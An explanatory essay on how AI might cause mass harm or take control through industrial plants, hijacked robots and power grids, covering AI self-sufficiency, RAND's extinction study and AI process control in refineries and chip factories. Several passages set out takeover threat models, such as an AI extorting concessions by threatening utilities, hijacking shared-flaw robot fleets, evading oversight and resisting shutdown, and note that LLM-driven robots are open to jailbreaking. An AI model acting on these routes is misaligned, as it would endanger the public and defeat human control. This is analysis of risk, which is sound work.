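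AI could help attackers most with tailoring an attack to each plant. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers once had to obtain specialised devices or study technical manuals before they could target the devices. AI now reduces the time and expertise they need, although it hasn't fundamentally changed how they break in. If an expert team needed a year to study one plant, studying 100 different plants for an attack would take 100 team-years. An AI that could study each one in a day, and run many copies of itself, would remove much of that obstacle.

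There is some evidence that models can do part of this. The security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about possible targets and asked them to plan complete attacks on industrial systems. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that three models succeeded in about 90 per cent of their attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 18 to 32 per cent. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, came from outside the United States and succeeded 36 per cent of the time.

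Frenos did not name the models, so nobody outside the company can tell why some leading ones did so much worse than others. Its researchers used a fairly simple set-up and think that better tools would have raised the scores. But the models only had to produce plans, not carry them out against a working plant, where equipment may differ from its documentation and staff may notice that something is wrong. The Ukrainian and Saudi cases suggest that much can go wrong between planning an attack and damaging equipment.

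### The warnings of late 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, by three of its staff (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), describes attackers who use cheap AI models to run software made for testing an organisation's defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness. They were faster, cheaper and more persistent than attacks by people alone, but also noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that this might not last. It thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

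A company can update its laptops overnight, but a plant may run the same controller for decades and be unable to stop production to replace it. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old equipment across critical national infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

The FBI followed on 5 December with a warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Its statement, quoted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), counts government and law enforcement as critical infrastructure sectors, so a raid on a police database would qualify. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tools automate every step from the first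 scan of a target to the theft of data. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to *FBI* (ThreatRoundup, 2026). The FBI named no victims and did not say how many attacks there had been.

Neither agency reported any physical damage. The summer's attacks on waterworks did have physical effects, but accounts of them describe pressure changes and lost automation, with no wrecked equipment or deaths. So far AI has mostly helped human attackers work faster, and the attackers who use it most have been after data. None of these cases involved an AI that decided on its own to attack a plant.

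Manual operation limited the damage in New Jersey, as it had in Ukraine, but many organisations could not rely on it for long. The website The IT Nerd (2026) describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. Some of the rest could presumably keep part of their service going. Still, an attack that disabled automation for a month would be much more serious than one that disabled it for an afternoon, even if it damaged no equipment.

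### Robots with a shared weakness

Unlike plants, which differ from one another, robots of the same model have the same body and usually the same software, so an attack that works on one should work on all of them. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND worry most about this. They imagine a state, or an AI acting alone, finding a flaw common to many robots and giving them instructions that they would carry out intelligently. They compare such robots to an "insider threat", the security term for a trusted employee who turns against the organisation, because the robots would already be inside homes, offices and factories.

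Their estimate of the harm depends on who is giving the orders:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Stalking or threatening leaders, key staff and their families | A sustained campaign of violence | An insurgency that combines people, AI and robots | General warfare with people, AI and robots |
| Organised group | Stalking or threatening rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several attacks with mass casualties |
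| Individual | Stalking people and their families, or extorting money | Isolated assaults | One attack with mass casualties | None |

In the table, Vermeer and colleagues assume that the attackers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They judge what each attacker could do but don't estimate how likely any of it is. The table has no row for an AI that acts for itself, but in the text they mention a misaligned AGI, one whose aims conflict with those of people, alongside the most capable adversaries, which would put it in the top row.

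The distinction between a group and an individual may not hold with the technology that the table assumes. Groups can do more harm than individuals largely because they have more people to do the work and can divide the planning. One person with thousands of hijacked robots and an AI to coordinate them might have the same advantages. Vermeer and colleagues themselves suggest that AI agents could one day hijack robots for hire.

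In their scenario, besides causing the fires, an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity and damage a significant part of its oil refining. People would stop trusting robots until somebody had found the flaw. Repairs might be slow because robots would by then have taken over many of the jobs that once kept skilled workers in practice. A plant that had dismissed its manual operators would have a similar shortage of practiced workers.

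Robots of different makes can also share a weakness if they run similar software. Perlo and colleagues cite research showing that robots run by large language models inherit the models' vulnerability to "jailbreaking", in which somebody words a request to get around the safety rules. Two manufacturers might therefore build quite different robots around the same model without knowing that the robots share a flaw.

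The concern is mostly about the future. The millions of robots in use today are largely vehicles, drones and machines built for one job. A robot vacuum cleaner can't carry explosives, whoever controls it, which is one reason RAND favours specialised designs. A hijacked fleet of driverless cars would already be dangerous, and the risk calculation is less reassuring for cars than for a chemical plant, because a car has few safeguards between its software and a pedestrian, and nothing quite like a relief valve.

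### How far this route could go

An attack on existing plants could cause mass harm. A single disaster on the scale of Bhopal would qualify, and an AI would not have to build anything or recruit anyone to cause it. The obstacles are the safeguards that use no software and the work of tailoring an attack to each site, and AI reduces only that work. An attack on many plants would probably fail at most of them but could still kill thousands of people at the rest.

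The power grid might be a deadlier target than chemical plants, because so much else depends on it. During the February 2021 winter storm in Texas, more than four million homes and businesses lost power, many of them for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. A blackout that lasted months would stop water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries across a whole region. An attacker would have to destroy equipment, not just switch it off, to cause a blackout that long. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and a replacement can take years to arrive. No known intrusion has destroyed grid equipment on anything like this scale.

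Lasting control would be much harder. An AI might extract concessions by threatening to shut off water and power, and the survey on manual operation suggests that many utilities would be under pressure within days. But their engineers would immediately start disconnecting equipment and rebuilding the control systems. The AI would have to keep its access despite their efforts, while relying on many of them to keep the plants working. Its position would be stronger if the owners had put it in charge and could no longer run the plants without it, because they would then have to choose between obeying it and going without power.

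An AI could not cause human extinction through these plants alone. Killing eight billion people would take more than 500,000 disasters like Bhopal, even at 15,000 deaths each, and the world has far fewer factories with so much poison so close to so many people. Destroying the power grid would also leave survivors, and it would cut off the electricity the AI runs on.

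## What would AI need before it could do without people?

An AI that killed the people who run the power grid would almost certainly lose its electricity. Data centres also need fuel, spare parts and repairs, and people provide nearly all of them. If an AI killed everyone before machines could do this work, it would shut down too, so an AI that cared about surviving would have to keep people alive until then. This is the dependence argument, and it is why many people think extinction has to wait for robots and automated factories, even if mass harm does not.

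The novelist Samuel Butler argued as early as 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce, according to *Wanted*, an online discussion that collected arguments of this kind. One contributor had interviewed the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who gave two reasons for machines to keep people around. It is very hard to remove every dependency from a complicated system, and people would serve as a backup, because they would build intelligent machines again if all the existing ones failed. Another contributor pointed out that an AI could need people and still treat them badly, and a third asked whether it might kill them anyway.

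### A day, a year and a decade without people

Suppose everyone died tonight and left a large data centre running. A 100-megawatt site uses 2,400 megawatt-hours of electricity a day. An efficient gas power station would burn roughly 400,000 cubic metres of gas to generate that much, and compressors would have to keep pushing the gas along the pipeline. Automatic controls would keep the power on for a while, but nobody would repair the faults as they built up. Once the grid failed, the data centre would run on its diesel generators, which usually have enough fuel for a day or two. A site with its own solar panels and batteries would last longer.

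Over a year, breakdowns inside the building would matter more. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about half of them caused by faults in the processors or their memory. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required significant work by staff. But software can't replace a dead processor; it can only work around it. If each of those 200 or so faults had destroyed a processor, Meta would have been losing about 8 per cent of its processors a year. After ten years without replacements, a little over 40 per cent would have been left. Many of the real faults were milder, but hardware tends to fail more often as it ages, and pumps and network switches also wear out.

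Without people to trim them, trees would grow into power lines. Overgrown trees in Ohio helped start the 2003 blackout that cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Lee wrote in Understanding AI in 2023 that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

Within a decade or so, the AI would need new chips. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk at the research organisation METR, describes what making them would involve in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers and etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print fine patterns using light. They would also have to build power stations and buildings to house the chips. The machines in a chip factory come from other factories, which in turn need machines from still more factories. Cotra told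 the podcast 80,000 Hours that people seldom discuss how hard it would be for AI to automate that entire chain.

Clara Collier, who moderated Cotra and Lee's debate, doubted that anyone could separate the supply chain from the rest of the economy. A quartz mine needs lorries, for example, and the lorries need tyres. There may be little profit in automating each small supporting industry, so Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of that work.

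### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a test for when this dependence would end. AI would be self-sufficient if AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The definition covers the chips, factories, power stations and robots as well as the software. To meet it, the AI systems would have to repair their equipment, build more of it, and find substitutes whenever a source of power or raw material ran short. They might also have to cope with pollution from their own industry and with geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the sun and can disable power grids.

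To do without people, an AI would need robots already in place as well as the skill to do people's work. Suppose an AI could run every power station in the world, but people still did the work because nobody had installed the robots. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build robots before the power failed. Cotra thinks this situation would not last long, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own work once they could. She also expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining people are.

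Cotra's definition is stricter than the dependence argument requires. An AI could survive the loss of all humans without being self-sufficient at the time, as long as it became self-sufficient before its equipment wore out. With a warehouse full of spare chips, a large solar farm and enough robots to start building others, it might have several years to do so. Cotra allows for something like this when she says that AI systems without enough robots might find "a creative solution".

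### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency would probably come gradually. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds that an industry would cross on the way. She asks how much output the industry would lose if all its human workers disappeared, and how much if all its AI systems did instead. The table gives invented figures for an industry that produces 100 units a year with both.

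| Threshold | Output without people | Output without AI | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 60 | Removing people stops all production |
| Adequacy | 5 | 40 | AI can produce something on its own |
| Parity | 50 | 45 | Removing AI costs more than removing people |
| Supremacy | 110 | 10 | Removing people increases output |

The two losses need not add up to 100 per cent, because people and machines depend on each other. In Cotra's example of farming, harvests would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without machines, and would fall by 100 per cent without people, since tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle. Farming has therefore not even reached adequacy. Chess has reached supremacy, because a person playing with a computer's help contributes nothing, even though they can still draw against another computer by always following the advice they get.

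Cotra applies the thresholds to two industries she expects to set the pace for the others. She thought that AI agents doing AI research without people would probably get stuck and that progress would stop within weeks. But she said she would not be totally shocked if research had already reached adequacy. Probably nobody would notice, since no company would hand over its research to AI that could barely do it. At parity, AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, and she thinks supremacy might follow within a year.

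Adequacy in AI production, the whole chain from mines and power stations to finished chips, roughly corresponds to the barest form of self-sufficiency. Cotra expects research to come first and to produce AI systems that can learn physical skills from far less data. Production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough actuators. By the time production reached supremacy, people would do more harm than good at any physical task with a measurable result, every country would rely on an automated army, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

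Adequacy, the ability to produce something without people, might not be enough to keep an AI population going. Suppose 10 million chips are in use, a tenth of them fail each year, and people and machines together make 5 million new ones a year. If everyone dies and production falls by 90 per cent, to 500,000 a year, the stock will shrink to 5 million chips, where yearly failures equal production. The AI population has then halved but survives. If production falls by 99.9 per cent, the stock will shrink towards 50,000 chips, which may be too few to run the mines and factories that make them. If so, the system would collapse.

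### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient by early 2036 and might do so by 2031. She told 80,000 Hours that AI would probably surpass the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s. It could then use human workers to build robots, either on its own initiative or because people wanted them. Within perhaps a year or two, AI might control enough machinery to run chip factories, repair them and gather their raw materials.

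Cotra gives commercial reasons for expecting this to happen quickly. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, can easily supply. They therefore have a strong motive to automate chip-making, and they could buy or build the parts of the supply chain that lag behind. She doubts that regulation, custom or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary skills.

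Her forecast also depends on how soon AI can do its own research. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to just under 30. AI had completed programming projects that would have taken a person months, although it still showed poor judgement when results were hard to check. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of his post, gives his median date for parity in AI research as early 2031. His median for parity in AI production and conflict together is late 2034, so he too seems to expect the physical work to follow within a few years.

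Lee's median estimate is that self-sufficient AI is 50 years away. He gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never arriving. His timeline is long because he expects AI to lack enough suitable robots, though he has said he wouldn't be surprised if it had the necessary mental abilities within ten years.

He bases this largely on robots he has written about. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's wheeled robots deliver lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects a mixture of repairs, reliability and thin profits. He also recalls that Waymo's driverless cars handled 99 per cent of situations correctly ten years ago, and that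 nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

As Collier pointed out in the debate, a robot that delivers sandwiches is a weak guide to one that makes chips, because investors will pay far more for the chips. Lee replied that a factory without workers would save on wages but might not make chips much faster, and that the bottleneck might be the staff's tacit knowledge. Lee's Waymo example is stronger. The company had a strong profit incentive to hurry, but it still took years to deal with rare situations. An AI that had to maintain a whole economy would meet many more of them.

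Cotra and Lee disagree partly about how many robots an AI would need and how long they would last. Cotra thinks millions might be enough, while Lee speaks of 100 million to a billion. In the debate, Cotra suggested extrapolating from a steady trend in production, as one can for solar panels. If manufacturers made 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years, and 100 million a little over three years later. If each robot lasted only a year, about 5 million would be working at the end of the tenth year, which might still be enough by Cotra's estimate. If each lasted only a week, as in Lee's example of a robot with a weak elbow motor, about 100,000 would be working, well below either estimate.

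Both of them named observations from the next two or three years that would change their minds. Cotra would expect AI to become self-sufficient later if general-purpose robotics stagnated or if automation didn't take over more of the work in chip-making and power generation. She would like someone to map the entire chain, count the people it needs and track how that number changes. She would also watch the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoid robots produced.

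Lee would watch the number, abilities, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. If their numbers rose rapidly, he would take it as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good, because people could give machines bigger knobs to suit clumsy hands. If robotics advanced quickly but manufacturers produced few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential. Cotra would not draw that conclusion if specialised robots were taking over the chain, so the same news could make each of them more confident in their own view.

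We would learn little from either set of observations about self-copying technology, which might let a superintelligent AI do without ordinary robots. Cotra finds it hard to justify a very low probability for this.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Vermeer's team at RAND began its 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that the team asked only whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to.

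The team considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. It examined three ways AI might bring about a nuclear attack: a government might give AI a role in its decisions, AI might deceive the people who make them, or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if AI aimed the weapons at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

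To spread pathogens, an AI would need people or generally capable robots to do the physical work. It might also no longer be running by the time it had to reach isolated survivors. Once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the RAND study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

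The team concluded that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. It considered far more potent greenhouse gases a possible refutation of its hypothesis, but AI's role in producing them was unclear.

The study lists operating without human maintainers as one of four capabilities an AI would need. The need is clear for pathogens but less clear for greenhouse gases, some of which stay in the atmosphere for centuries. If an AI released enough of them, the planet would keep warming even if the AI shut down the next day. According to The Sociable, the minimum requirements for that scenario were large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective of causing extinction, with no mention of surviving without people. Dependence on people would still deter an AI that wanted to survive, but it would not need to be self-sufficient to cause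 extinction.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on threats to humanity, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that a very advanced AI need not limit itself to three methods people have already thought of. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to show that extinction is impossible, but it does not help estimate how likely the unknown methods are.

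### Testing the dependence argument

The argument assumes that the AI wants to survive. There is good reason to expect this of many AI systems, since an AI can do more towards almost any long-term goal if it continues to exist. But an AI that could complete its goal quickly, or that was following the orders of a person who wanted everyone dead, might not care what happened afterwards. An AI that did want to survive could also overestimate how well its robots would manage without human help.

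Vermeer says that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that catastrophe does not require hostility or an intention to harm people, and might result from failures within organisations or from competition to deploy AI. But they also count the irreversible collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human power as catastrophes, so the two positions conflict less than they appear to. An AI's dependence on people would not stop it from causing a collapse through carelessness, even though the collapse might damage its own supply of electricity and chips.

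An AI could survive without people at adequacy, before they became useless to it, but it would lose a great deal of production. In the invented figures above, killing everyone would cut its output by 95 per cent at adequacy and by 50 per cent at parity, but raise it at supremacy. An AI with plenty of time would therefore have good reason to wait, while one that expected people to shut it down next month might accept the loss. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a superintelligence well past adequacy. They argue that people would only slow it down in building a power plant or designing an experiment, and that it could get a wider range of ideas by designing other AIs.

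The argument is weakest against lasting control, because an AI can rule people while it depends on them. The Existential Risk Observatory gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The Netherlands surrendered after the bombing killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 per cent of its nine million inhabitants. The comparison leaves out the German army, which was already in the country and stayed to occupy it. An AI without robots would need people to do that job. But the example still shows that a ruler can gain control of a population without killing most of it.

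Cotra likewise thinks it plausible that AI could have robust control over the world while people still did key physical tasks, and she warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that AI systems at the time could not make humanity lose control. Axios lists abilities they would have to improve, including long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems. An AI could acquire most of these through better software, and none requires mining quartz or making its own chips.

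An AI that had gained control in this way could also have people build the robots it lacked, and wait until it had enough to do without people.

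## How much of a chemical plant or a chip factory does AI already run?

To replace people in the AI supply chain, machines would have to run facilities like refineries, chemical works and chip factories. Computers already do most of the minute-to-minute control there, but very little of their software is AI in the usual sense of a program that has learned its task. People still do nearly all the repairs.

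### Three kinds of process control

Most control loops in industry use a formula that the engineer Nicolas Minorsky proposed in 1922, according to Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese company that makes control systems. Engineers call it PID control, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. For a cooling valve, the controller subtracts the target temperature from the measured one to get the error, e, and then calculates how far to open the valve beyond its normal position, u:

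u(t) = Kp × e(t) + Ki × ∫ e(t) dt + Kd × de(t)/dt

Engineers "tune" the controller by choosing the constants Kp, Ki and Kd to suit the equipment.

In the reactor that should stay at 80°C, the cooling valve might normally be 40 per cent open. The proportional term responds to the present error. If the tank is at 82°C and Kp is 5, this term opens the valve by another 10 percentage points, to 50 per cent. If the reaction now needs the valve to stay at 50 per cent, the temperature will settle at 82°C, because the valve would start to close again if the error shrank. The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps opening the valve until the error has gone. The derivative term responds to the speed of the change, so it opens the valve early when the temperature is climbing fast. Bad tuning can make the valve move too far, and the temperature then swings above and below the target.

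*Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, by Desborough and Miller, both then at the control company Honeywell, describes the industry around 2000. A refinery, paper mill or chemical plant typically had between 500 and 5,000 basic controllers, and the continuous process industries had about three million in total. Of 11,600 controllers surveyed, 97 per cent used PID.

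Model-based advanced control handles many variables together, usually through model predictive control, which relies on a mathematical model of the process. Every minute or so, the software predicts what the plant would do over the next hour or more under different sequences of settings, picks the cheapest sequence that stays within the limits, and carries out only its first step. Then it measures again and repeats the calculation. In most plants, it changes the targets of the PID controllers beneath it, and they move the valves.

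Desborough and Miller put the engineering cost of the models at $250 to $1,000 for each pairing of one input with one output, so a unit with 10 inputs and 20 outputs could need 200 pairings and cost up to $200,000. They also found that as many as 30 per cent of these advanced controllers were out of action, and that operators had restricted a similar number so tightly that they had no effect.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. It tries an action, receives a cost, and gradually improves its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each state of the plant. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write the goal in a form that comes down to this:

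minimise the expected value of (cost at step 1 + cost at step 2 + …), while keeping the probability that the plant is within its limits at each step at or above 1 − δ

A designer might train the program to minimize the squared error in a tank's level plus the steam used times some weight. If the weight is too high, the program will learn to let the level drift in order to save steam. If δ, the allowed chance of being outside the limits at each step, is one in a thousand and the controller acts once a minute, the plant could still spend almost a minute and a half outside its limits each day. Many methods keep to the limits only on average, which Bloor and colleagues consider insufficient for most engineering systems. Standard reinforcement learning also doesn't guarantee that a process will settle at its target, or settle at all. Researchers therefore often combine it with older methods, for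 example by letting a learned program choose the targets while a model predictive controller enforces the limits.

### Two valves in Yokkaichi

The best-known use of reinforcement learning in a working chemical plant is on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. The chemical company JSR owned the plant until April 2022, when it sold the business to the oil company ENEOS, which named it ENEOS Materials.

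Two of the column's valves were hard to automate because they affected several things at once. The liquid had to stay near a fixed level to protect product quality. Staff also wanted to heat the column with as much waste heat as possible, to save steam. Rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. Staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* said they had tried both the plant's ordinary control system and advanced control, and neither had worked. Operators therefore reset the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

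Yokogawa and JSR began work in August 2020. They built a simulator of the column and used it to train FKDPP, a learning algorithm that Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Controlling several valves is difficult partly because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Two valves with ten settings each have 100 combinations, and 13 such valves would have ten trillion. FKDPP keeps the problem manageable by breaking the choice up valve by valve.

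The engineers then checked how the program would have behaved against past operating records, including periods when something went wrong, and against live data from the plant. They asked experienced operators whether its instructions made sense. When they could not explain its behaviour, or could not see how it would save energy, they trained it further. For about six months, the program only gave advice, and operators typed the settings they accepted into the control system themselves.

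On 17 January 2022 the team let the program set the valves directly. It ran for 35 days without anyone taking over manually, and all the product met its specification. The operators were nervous at first. Several phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

After a maintenance shutdown, the test continued for most of a year, while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reported that steam use and the resulting carbon dioxide emissions were 40 per cent lower than under manual control, and that ENEOS Materials had officially adopted the system. The 40 per cent refers only to the steam that operators had previously used to maintain the liquid level, not to the whole plant's steam use. By 2026 the program had been in routine use for more than four years. It held the level to within about 5 per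 cent of the target, and the staff hoped to reach 2 per cent with a new model.

All these figures come from the two companies, which have an interest in good results. Yokogawa, which sells the technology, also sponsored Control Global's coverage. The 2023 announcement said the same control model had kept working after changes to the plant during a shutdown, while the later interview said a new version started after the 2022 shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but it is hard to tell how much retraining the system needs. The system's years of operation are more convincing than the percentages, because a plant that sells its product every day would have switched off a controller that kept spoiling it.

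The program has physical control, because it moves valves without anyone approving each adjustment, but it controls only two valves on one column. A typical plant has 500 to 5,000 controllers, so two would be less than half a per cent of them. The program must stay within fixed limits, and the plant's alarms, automatic interlocks and safety instrumented system can still act. Operators watch it and can return to ordinary control at any time. Engineers built the simulator, defined the costs and are refining the model. The rest of the plant still has its usual staff.

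### Larger trials, and how much AI they hand over

ENEOS also uses an AI system from the Japanese company Preferred Networks at its refinery in Kawasaki. The system has run a butadiene extraction unit since January 2023, according to Preferred Networks (2023). A year later it took over a crude distillation unit, which splits crude oil into fractions such as petrol and diesel. This unit has 930 sensors, and people needed years of experience to run it, according to ENEOS (2024). The AI tracks 24 key quantities and adjusts 13 valves at once, including when the refinery switches to a different crude oil and conditions change throughout the unit. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both systems as in regular operation.

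In Saudi Arabia, Yokogawa installed several cooperating AI agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. They control a unit that uses liquid chemicals called amines to strip acidic gases out of natural gas. Engineers trained the agents on a simulator, then handed over the unit in three phases. Yokogawa (2025) reported initial savings of 10 to 15 per cent in amine and steam and about 5 per cent in electricity, and said operators intervened much less, though a detailed evaluation was still under way.

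These systems all do a fixed job on one unit. Honeywell (2026) aims more broadly to have AI agents handle abnormal situations for the control-room operator. It demonstrated its new system, Experion Cognition, at the plastics maker Borouge's complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. In several pilots, the system predicted alarms 5 to 10 minutes ahead on average. Handling alarms is one of the hardest parts of an operator's job. Desborough and Miller describe operators who make hundreds of interventions in a shift, and "alarm floods" in which so many warnings arrive together that nobody can find the cause.

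The Ruwais trial was a proof of concept, and the benefits are mostly forecasts. PROCESS Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations* lists a potential efficiency gain of up to 20 per cent and a potential 20 per cent cut in downtime. Honeywell says the system makes both recommendations and automated decisions, but doesn't say how many decisions go ahead without approval. Borouge calls the project the first autonomous AI operations in petrochemicals. ENEOS Materials had a program moving valves four years earlier, so "first" must refer to something wider, presumably the control room.

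Other companies prefer to use AI only for advice. The German chemical company Evonik uses it at its sites in Marl and Antwerp to find efficient settings for separating 1-butene from similar molecules. Conventional simulations are accurate but too slow to use while the plant is running, so the team simulated more than a million operating conditions in advance and trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. Steam use per tonne fell by about 6 per cent in the first applications. A human operator still makes the final decision. A pilot at Evonik's Singapore site with the software company Imubit is also "open-loop", meaning that the software does not carry out its own recommendations, according to GlobeNewswire's *Evonik and Imubit launch AI pilot in Singapore* (2026).

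Companies rarely announce failed trials, and some may run successful systems without publicity, so the known cases are a poor guide to the total number. Researchers who work with real equipment are cautious about how easily the method will spread. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) draws on a deployment in a research factory, where engineers could control the conditions, and predicts further technical, organisational and economic difficulties in commercial factories.

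### How many loops do people run by hand?

Older kinds of control also leave much to people. *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations*, by Yokogawa's van der Bijl, cites an industry estimate that more than 65 per cent of control loops underperform and up to 30 per cent run in manual mode, with an operator setting the valve and the automatic calculation off. Nash (2020) traces both figures to a 1993 article by David Ender, the president of a control company, who based them on his firm's projects at hundreds of sites. Nash considers them anecdotal because plants at the time could not collect enough data to check them.

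Later surveys give different results. Desborough and Miller classified 26,000 controllers and found only 32 per cent acceptable or excellent. Another 36 per cent were "open loop", meaning they were in manual mode or stuck at a limit for much of the time. Some of these were working as intended, such as controllers that a plant needs only at start-up. Nash's company, Control Station, found much better results at 116 sites, where 14 per cent of controllers spent most of their time outside their normal mode and 20 per cent clearly needed tuning.

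Plants may have improved in the meantime, but the samples also differ. Control Station's data came from customers who had already bought software to monitor their loops, so they probably took more care than most. Individual plants can be much worse, and one described in Chemical Engineering's *Why Control Loop Optimization Is More Important Than Ever* had more than 40 per cent of its loops in manual mode. Nearly everyone who publishes such figures also sells ways to fix the problem. A fair guess is that a typical plant today runs between a tenth and a third of its loops by hand.

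In *Closing the Gap Between PID Performance and the Bottom Line*, Rice (2026) argues that advanced systems cannot make up for a badly tuned loop beneath them. An AI that changes a temperature target achieves little if the valve controller never reaches the target. But software may still be able to run a loop that is in manual mode. The operator often enters the valve position on a screen, and software with the right access could enter it instead. AI took over the two valves in Yokkaichi this way, without any new machinery.

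### Inside a chip factory

A leading chip factory is more automated than most chemical plants. It builds chips on wafers, silicon discs 300 millimetres across, which go through more than 1,000 steps in about three months. Small vehicles on ceiling rails carry the wafers in sealed pods of up to 25 and lower the pods to the machines. In modern factories, people hardly ever carry wafers between machines.

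Software also decides which pod goes where. This is difficult because a wafer returns to the same kind of machine dozens of times, so new and half-finished wafers need the same machines. Some steps must start within hours of the previous one, before air or moisture spoils the surface. Many factories use rules their engineers wrote, and some have added mathematical optimisation or machine learning.

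A third group of programs corrects the machines as they drift. Suppose a machine deposits a film that should be 100 nanometres thick, at 2 nanometres a second. The software assumes that thickness = offset + 2 × time, and after each batch it updates its estimate of the offset:

new offset = λ × (measured thickness − 2 × time) + (1 − λ) × old offset

If the old offset is zero, the machine runs for 50 seconds, and in this example the film comes out 104 nanometres thick. With λ at 0.5, the new offset is 2, so the next batch gets 49 seconds. If the machine really has drifted by 4 nanometres, the next film will be 102 nanometres thick, the one after that 101, and so on. A larger λ would correct the drift faster but would also react more to measurement errors. Factories have used this method for decades, and it is closer to the integral term of a PID controller than to modern AI.

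People do much of the maintenance on the machines. In an etching machine, for example, the electrically charged gas that cuts patterns into the wafer also wears away parts of the chamber and leaves deposits on its walls. Technicians open the chamber, clean it, replace the worn parts and seal it again, and they usually run test wafers before production restarts. Robots are beginning to help. In 2024 the equipment maker Lam Research introduced a mobile robot arm that can clean a chamber, fit replacement parts and tighten bolts, but a technician brings it to the machine and operates it.

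Finding a fault can be harder than repairing it, because the fault may show up only weeks after the step that caused it. In early 2019 the chip maker TSMC had to scrap many wafers because a batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid used in printing, contained an abnormal ingredient. The company noticed the problem when wafers gave worse results than expected, and estimated that it lost about $550 million in revenue that quarter. Engineers also have to bring each new process into production, which involves changing hundreds of steps that affect one another and finding out why most of the early chips fail.

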